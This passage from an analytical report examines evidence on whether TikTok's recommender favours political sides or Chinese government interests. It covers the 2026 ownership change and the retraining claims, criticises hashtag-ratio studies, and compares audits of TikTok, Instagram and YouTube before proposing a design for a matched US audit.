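The comparison is harder because Pretti's death gave people a reason to post more about ICE at almost the same time as the ownership change. If the number of videos had doubled and TikTok had halved the views each one received, total views would have stayed the same. Views per video would be a better measure of reach, although a sudden rush of videos on one subject can also lower that figure through competition for viewers. The keyword "ice" may also have matched videos about the winter storm.

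The researchers had no access to private messages, so they could not test the "Epstein" complaint and could check only that public videos with the word had not disappeared. They also could not see individual feeds. One person's For You feed could have gone from 30% politics to 5% even if political videos received as many views as before from other people. The researchers asked readers to donate their TikTok data to help answer this question.

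View counts can also include people outside the United States, where ByteDance's global business still runs the recommender. If the joint venture demoted an American creator's video, views from Britain or Canada could hide part of the drop in US views.

The analysis is strong evidence against the accusation that the new owners had imposed a broad block on political videos that week, but much weaker evidence about whether they selectively demoted some of them. Guinaudeau told NPR that researchers would notice if TikTok stopped showing political content altogether, but that subtle changes to the recommender were nearly impossible to detect without better data.

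Guinaudeau and colleagues also worry that false accusations give a company less to lose by actually helping the president, if it expects people to accuse it of doing so whatever it does. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend". It is a reason to check accusations before repeating them, although the complaints did prompt researchers to investigate.

### What is known about the retrained recommender

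Public statements about the retraining give an unclear account of how far it has gone.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement about the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | The joint venture | It "will retrain, test, and update" the recommender on US user data |
| Early February | A TikTok spokeswoman | Nothing had changed since the new investors took over |
| March 6 | The venture's general counsel, in a letter to the White House | The venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" it |
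| May 29 | Markey | The venture had released no timeline or progress report |
| July 16 | Office of Legal Counsel | The venture "has revised" it |

The statements could all be true if the retraining began in February or March and had produced a new version by July. The July statement comes from the summary of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, but the reasoning that follows relies on the March letter and describes the work as still under way. The July statement is not independent confirmation, because the Office relied on the venture's description of its own system to answer a legal question about government phones, and the opinion does not report a test of the recommender.

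The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a 2022 law barring federal employees from using TikTok on official devices no longer applied to the app, because ByteDance no longer had a controlling stake and the venture was revising the most important part of the software. On August 10, the White House budget director withdrew the government's guidance on the ban and told agencies that they could use TikTok again (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). The decision shows that the administration was satisfied with the separation from ByteDance, but not whether the feed treats the parties equally. The administration would be a poor judge of that because it might benefit from a favourable feed.

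In his letter, Markey asked whether ByteDance handed over the code once or keeps supplying and monitoring it, and whether the licence covers ranking, content classification, moderation and eligibility filters. He also asked which models the venture will retrain, whether the training data include users' behaviour or only their profile details, and what data will flow back to ByteDance. He requested answers by June 18.

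The answers would matter for both fears. If ByteDance still designs the models that classify videos as political or unsuitable, the company could affect how widely political videos spread, even with all US data in Oracle's cloud. If the joint venture has taken over those models, it would be mainly responsible for any new partisan skew. But Markey focuses on Chinese influence and does not ask whether the American investors can request changes to the ranking or whether the venture tests its feed for partisan skew.

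### Evidence on the feed since the deal

The 2024 audit found a Republican lean in TikTok's recommendations to new accounts, so a similar lean in 2026 would not by itself show that the new owners had changed anything. Researchers need the same measurement from before and after January 22. TikTok showed mostly anti-Trump videos to the four balanced accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran that month, but nine days of viewing cannot establish a trend. Ibrahim and Girmay found no significant gap in reach between pro-Trump and anti-Trump accounts in the data they collected in April, but they had no figures from before the deal.

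Researchers could still reconstruct part of the missing baseline from viewing histories, which users can request from TikTok. They could recruit Americans from both parties, label the political videos each person watched from October 2025 onwards, and do the same for users in a country where ByteDance still runs the app, such as Britain. Subtracting the change in British feeds from the change in US feeds would help to account for changes TikTok made worldwide, but not for the effects of American news. Because an election year gives Americans more political videos to watch under any owner, the balance between pro-Trump and anti-Trump videos would be more informative than the total amount of political content. Researchers would still need a sample of uploads to see whether creators had changed what they posted.

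Complaints about news on TikTok continued after the outage. In June 2026, the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo published an article headlined *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News*. In Pew's late-August survey, seven months after the deal, about half of TikTok users still said they regularly got news there. The survey can't show which news the recommender favoured, or whether people were seeing less news than they would have under the old owners.

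#### The November midterms

In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, published *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026*. The report assessed how social platforms were preparing to protect the elections. Outsiders can examine such preparations more easily than they can examine recommendations. No research group appears to have published figures on how often TikTok recommended each party's videos during the campaign.

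In an undercover test before the election, NewsGuard found that 35% of the TikTok influencers it approached agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment (*Pay to Say*, 2026). TikTok bans paid political videos but can enforce the ban only against those it identifies. Its recommender can treat an undetected paid endorsement like any other video, so a campaign can gain reach without any change to the ranking. The test measured influencers' willingness to take the money, so it does not show how many such videos TikTok recommended or which party gained more.

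## Studies that compare the platforms directly

Separate audits found a Republican lean in TikTok's recommendations in 2024 and conflicting leans on YouTube. The audits used different accounts, labels and years, so their results don't show which platform leans further. Answering that question requires applying one method to several platforms at once. Few researchers have tried this, and most of those who did were studying China or European elections.

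### Hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

In November 2023, TikTok answered accusations of anti-Israel bias with a public letter that compared hashtag totals on its app with those on Instagram. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) turned the same method against TikTok. The institute, which works with Rutgers University, looked up how many posts carried each of about 60 hashtags and calculated

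$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{Instagram posts with the hashtag}}{\text{TikTok posts with the hashtag}}$$

It expected a ratio of 1.5 to 2 because Instagram has more users.

| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | 2.2 |
| US politics | 2.6 |
| Support for Palestinians | 1.3 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China | 11.1 |
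| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Kashmiri independence | 0.0016 |

The institute concluded that there was "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests. A Washington Examiner editorial called the study another reason to ban the app. Critics wrote rebuttals, one of which was cited at a Senate hearing on January 31, 2024, according to the Cato Institute (2024).

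The size of TikTok's shortfall on Tibet depends on whether pop culture is the right baseline. Instagram had 37.7 posts about Tibet for every one on TikTok, compared with 2.2 for pop culture. If 2.2 is also the normal ratio for Tibet, TikTok should have had about 17 posts for every 37.7 on Instagram (37.7 ÷ 2.2), so it had about 6% of the expected number.

#### Why the baseline changes with the subject

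In his rebuttal for the Cato Institute, Paul Matzko points out that the study's counts include every post since each platform began. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017. If TikTok suppressed nothing and got half as many posts as Instagram on every subject in every year from 2018 to 2023, Instagram's total would still be more than double TikTok's on subjects that people posted about before TikTok launched.

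| Interest in the subject | Instagram posts, 2011–2017 | Instagram posts, 2018–2023 | TikTok posts, 2018–2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began in 2018 | 0 | 600 | 300 | 2 |
| Steady throughout | 700 | 600 | 300 | 4.3 |
| Mostly before 2018 | 6,300 | 600 | 300 | 23 |

Tibet may be a case like the one in the last row. Matzko found that American searches for Tibet spiked in April 2008 and December 2016. The 2008 spike is less relevant than he suggests because neither Instagram nor TikTok existed yet, but the 2016 spike could have added many posts to Instagram and none to TikTok.

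The difference in the platforms' ages is a weaker explanation for the gap in Hong Kong posts, because the largest protests took place in 2019, when people could use both apps. Newser reports 206 Instagram posts with #HongKongProtests for every one on TikTok. TikTok was much smaller in 2019 than in 2023, which would account for some of the gap. Comparing hashtags about other 2019 events would show how much.

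The platforms' audiences also differ in age. According to figures Matzko cites, the largest age group is 10 to 19 among TikTok's US users and 25 to 34 among Instagram's. People who were students during the Tibetan unrest of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet than people who were very young children at the time.

Regional availability matters most for Kashmir, a territory that India and Pakistan both claim. India banned TikTok in 2020 but still allows Instagram, so Indians who oppose Kashmiri independence can post about it on Instagram but not on TikTok. This would change the political mix of posts, but it can't explain why TikTok had 229,231,866 posts with the three Kashmir hashtags while Instagram had 370,407. TikTok's total is about one post for every seven of its users worldwide. Automated posting or a counting error seems more likely than that many sincere posts.

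#### Placebo hashtags and the institute's reply

Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* looked at hashtags in the same data that China's government has no obvious reason to care about. These serve as controls, so their ratios should be close to the baseline if the method is sound, but #Potus had a ratio of 19.4, #ProLife 6.8, #HarryStyles 3.8 and #Trump2024 0.6. By the institute's reasoning, TikTok would be suppressing posts about the US presidency more than posts about Taiwan. #ProLife and #Trump2024 are both mostly Republican hashtags, but the first would count as suppressed and the second as amplified.

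The placebos show that a ratio of 11 or 15 can arise without any Chinese interest in the subject, but they don't fully account for the China results, because single hashtags vary more than totals for a group. A better set of placebos would include old causes unconnected with China, such as #BringBackOurGirls, the 2014 campaign for schoolgirls kidnapped in Nigeria.

The institute did not answer Reason's question about the launch dates. Its researchers had already defended the study in NBC News' *TikTok’s content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*, arguing that the pattern was too clear to ignore and not easily explained by organic factors. TikTok's later launch and younger audience could push the ratios for several of these subjects in the same direction, so the consistency is weaker evidence than it looks.

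Another defence of the study is that TikTok had used the method first. A Canadian MP made this point when TikTok told a parliamentary committee that the study had been debunked, according to openparliament.ca. In *TikTok Editorial Analysis*, Schneier (2024) initially thought the methodology looked sound. Commenting on the post, J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, replied that TikTok's use of an unreliable method did not justify repeating it. Matias's main objection was that the two platforms have different users and creators, who may post about different things.

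Hashtag totals also don't measure how TikTok recommends videos, because a demoted video still counts towards the total. The totals would fall if TikTok removed posts, blocked a hashtag or discouraged people from using it. According to TikTok, #standwithIsrael had fewer videos than #freePalestine but 68% more views per video in the United States.

### Searches about China on all three platforms

In August 2024, the Network Contagion Research Institute noted that nobody could repeat the hashtag study because TikTok had since disabled the tool that supplied the totals. The institute's researchers switched to test accounts. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024 the researchers used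 each account to search for "Tiananmen", "Tibet", "Uyghur" or "Xinjiang", the region where most Uyghurs live. They aimed to collect the first 300 videos for each term on each platform. Two analysts labelled every video, and a third settled disagreements.

Adding up the four searches gives these shares:

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of the Chinese government | 8% | 47% | 29% |
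| Favourable to its interests | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Neutral | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Irrelevant | 53% | 5% | 10% |
| Videos collected | 1,040 | 1,200 | 1,195 |

TikTok returned the smallest share of critical videos for all four terms. Among the relevant results, critical videos were still least common on TikTok, at 17%, compared with 33% on YouTube and 50% on Instagram. This comparison is much better evidence than the hashtag totals because it records what each platform showed to similar accounts in the same two weeks.

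The difference is still hard to attribute to Chinese influence. For "Uyghur", critical videos made up 84% of results on Instagram, 19% on YouTube and 11% on TikTok. Instagram and YouTube, both American, differed by 65 percentage points, while YouTube and TikTok differed by 8, so something other than Chinese ownership can produce very large gaps.

Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that irrelevant videos may distract people from sensitive subjects. A shortage of relevant videos would produce a similar pattern, and TikTok's results for "Tiananmen" ran out after 158. Recommendations on YouTube Shorts, which has no Chinese owner, also moved quickly from Taiwan and the South China Sea to entertainment.

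The researchers then tested whether popularity explained the results. TikTok returned three favourable videos for every critical one, even though the critical ones had four times as many likes on average (about 114,000 compared with 28,000). Dividing the ratio of favourable to critical videos by the same ratio for likes gives 12 on TikTok, 3.9 on Instagram and 2.5 on YouTube. A value of 1 would mean results were in proportion to likes, so all three platforms over-represented favourable videos relative to their likes, TikTok by far the most.

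That calculation has a selection problem, because if TikTok's search returned only the best-known critical videos, their average would be high. Those videos had to reach a large audience to collect so many likes. That is hard to reconcile with a blanket policy of hiding criticism, but it doesn't rule out a filter on search.

In a survey of 1,214 Americans, people who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more highly. The correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for Instagram, and the difference was not statistically significant. TikTok use still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for demographics and use of other platforms. People with a better opinion of China may be more willing to use a Chinese app, so the survey can't show that using TikTok caused the higher ratings.

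#### What carries over to American parties

Very little of this applies to disputes between Republicans and Democrats. Politicians in both parties criticise China, so a shortage of videos about the Uyghurs does not favour either. Finkelstein and colleagues propose that the motive is to protect the Chinese government's reputation, which gives no clear prediction about abortion or gun control. The researchers' accounts used search, whereas the main partisan complaints are about feeds. The tests took place 18 months before TikTok's US business changed owners. On YouTube, the researchers used a computer and left out Shorts, so they compared ordinary YouTube videos with TikTok's short ones.

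In the study, Instagram and YouTube differed by 65 percentage points on one search term, so a ten-point gap in partisan skew between two platforms would be weak evidence of deliberate bias on either.

### European election tests

The studies that come closest to a partisan comparison of the platforms are European. Their results concern European parties and can't be applied to American ones, but their methods could be used in a US study.

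#### Five German users

Democracy Reporting International's test before the February 2025 German election also covered TikTok. In *Filtered for You*, Weinmann, Denkovski and Giannaccini gave each of the five test users a TikTok account and an Instagram account. Each user searched for chosen hashtags and accounts and liked about 20 videos before the scrolling began on February 17. The researchers counted only TikTok videos and Instagram Reels, which are similar formats. Across the 1,000 videos, political content made up 50.7% of those on TikTok and 36.6% of those on Instagram.

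| Test user | Political share on TikTok | Political share on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in politics | 0% | 18.0% |
| Interested in all parties | 64.6% | 41.3% |
| Left-leaning (SPD, The Left, Greens) | 56.0% | 37.1% |
| Centre-right (CDU, FDP) | 67.3% | 31.3% |
| AfD (far right) and BSW (left-wing populist) | 78.6% | 53.4% |

TikTok ranks as more political than Instagram in the overall figures, but that ranking depends on four of the five users being political. Those four averaged 67% political content on TikTok and 41% on Instagram. If 80% of real users resembled the uninterested one and the rest resembled that average, politics would make up about 13% of what people saw on TikTok and 23% on Instagram. The two apps would show equal shares if about 59% of users were uninterested.

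The apps also differed in how often they showed users political videos that matched their preferences. For the left-leaning user, 91.1% of political videos on TikTok did so, compared with 45.9% on Instagram. For the centre-right user, the share was lower on TikTok (28.4%) than on Instagram (45.2%). Each person had only one account on each app, so chance could explain much of these differences.

Weinmann and colleagues infer that TikTok's recommender was better at amplifying political content. But they did not count uploads, so German politicians may have posted more on TikTok. The mix of accounts they saw suggests this, with more official party accounts and news outlets on TikTok and more memes and satire on Instagram.

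#### Uploads as a baseline

A larger German study did count uploads. *Democracy in the feed* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) summarises it for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. Researchers at the University of Potsdam ran 268 accounts posing as people aged 21 to 25 on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. In the month before the election, they collected 2.6 million videos, of which 120,605 (fewer than 5%) concerned politics or a party.

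For TikTok, the researchers divided each party's share of the party videos in the test feeds by its share of the 10,000 videos that official party accounts uploaded. This gives an amplification ratio with uploads as the baseline.

| Party | Share of uploads | Share of feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 9.7% | 27.6% | 2.8 |
| BSW | 3.1% | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| AfD | 21.5% | 37.4% | 1.7 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 24.1% | 14.1% | 0.6 |
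| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% | 0.4 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 17.1% | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| FDP (liberal) | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.2 |

The AfD had the largest share of the feed, but TikTok amplified The Left more relative to how much each party posted. Finding this difference requires upload counts as well as feed shares. The ratios don't identify a cause. Engagement is only a partial explanation, because the SPD also had many views and likes but appeared relatively rarely. The ratios also leave out supporters' accounts, which post a lot of political material.

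The Potsdam team ran test accounts on TikTok, X, Instagram and YouTube but made the upload comparison only for TikTok and X, so the study can't show whether Instagram or YouTube amplified the same parties.

#### France, Romania and Finland

The Finnish think tank Sitra studied the feeds of users aged 18 to 24 on TikTok, Instagram and X in three countries. Politis' *Study Finds TikTok, Instagram And X Push More Right-Wing Content* reports that right-leaning political content appeared 58% more often than left-leaning content on average, which would make it about 61% of the two combined. This is a rightward lean compared with equal exposure, but right-leaning parties may have posted more. The average covers all three countries and platforms, so it can't be used to rank the platforms.

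For a study of Romania's 2025 presidential election, the digital rights group ApTI gave three adult accounts a political interest by having them follow all the candidates and do nothing else. A fourth account, marked as under age, followed educational and gaming content. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) reports that on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the adult accounts saw political posts from strangers about as often as posts from the candidates. During the legal ban on campaigning around the vote, 80% of posts in the under-age account's TikTok feed were political. One account is too few to generalise from, but the result contrasts with that of the German user who saw no politics on TikTok at all.

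### A fair test on American topics

No group appears to have published a matched audit of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube on US partisan topics in 2025 or 2026. The closest American study, a field experiment by Chmel and colleagues, covered all three platforms but tested the effect of following creators.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used the same browsing tool on both apps and found that politics made up about 9.7% of a TikTok feed and 41% of an Instagram one. The gap may not reflect a difference between the platforms, because the TikTok account followed German politics in early 2025 and used the For You feed, while the Instagram account followed American politics in 2024 and used Explore. The German five-user test found the opposite order, with more politics on TikTok than on Instagram. The two studies' German TikTok results are also far apart, despite coming from overlapping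 weeks (9.7% here, and 56% or more for each of the political users in the five-user test), probably because the teams trained their accounts and defined politics differently.

The smallest fair design would hold five things constant:

- **Weeks.** Accounts should run on all three platforms at the same time, since Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok results date quickly and a debate or a shooting can change every feed overnight.
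- **Surface.** The For You feed, Reels and Shorts are the closest match. This leaves out YouTube's longer political videos, which need a separate test.
- **Seeding.** Many campaigns and commentators post the same clip on all three apps, so every account seeded for one party could search for, follow and watch the same people and clips.
- **Labels.** The same people or models should label every video without knowing which platform it came from, using images and captions as well as speech.
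- **Supply.** For each platform, the team needs a sample of political uploads from the same weeks that does not come from its test feeds.

The same seeding may affect each platform differently. Nutakki and colleagues found that following politicians was enough to personalise new Instagram accounts. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos was not enough on TikTok, so the researchers added searches. However, Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts did become partisan after a day of only watching videos. A matched audit should therefore report how strongly each feed has responded to seeding, because a platform that personalises slowly could otherwise look politically balanced.

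For each platform, the main result could be the average of the partisan skew for Republican-seeded accounts and for Democratic-seeded ones:

$$\text{net lean} = \frac{s_R + s_D}{2}$$

A platform that favours each side's own content equally has a net lean of zero. The 2024 TikTok figures for Georgia, +51 and −22, average to a net lean of +14.5 points. The team would then subtract the partisan skew of the uploads. Suppose TikTok has a net lean of +10 and its uploads lean +10, while Instagram Reels has a net lean of +4 and its uploads lean −8. TikTok's feed would be more Republican, but its recommender would add nothing to the lean of its uploads, while Instagram's would shift the lean 12 points toward Republicans.

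The number of accounts depends on how much similar accounts differ. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in net lean between any two platforms, with a correction for making three comparisons, each platform needs roughly

$$n = \frac{10.5\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

accounts per party. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of skew among accounts with the same seeding, and *Δ* is the difference worth detecting. If *σ* is 15 points and *Δ* is 10, *n* is 24. Two parties on three platforms would take 144 accounts, and another 24 unseeded ones on each platform would bring the total to 216. The unseeded accounts matter because the German test gave the opposite ranking for a user with no interest in politics. About 57% of runs in the 2024 TikTok audit were usable, so a team with similar losses would need to start about 380. That is fewer than the 567 runs attempted in that audit on TikTok alone.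 The analysis should treat each account, not each recommended video, as one observation, to avoid the pseudoreplication that Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated.

Real viewing histories could show whether the test accounts resembled ordinary users, but they are harder to collect from TikTok than from YouTube. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, 1,149 people supplied YouTube histories and 466 supplied TikTok data, but only 119 of the TikTok files included a viewing history. TikTok takes several days to prepare the files, so participants had to return for a separate survey to upload them. A study that relied on donated histories would need to recruit far more TikTok users than YouTube users to get samples of equal size.
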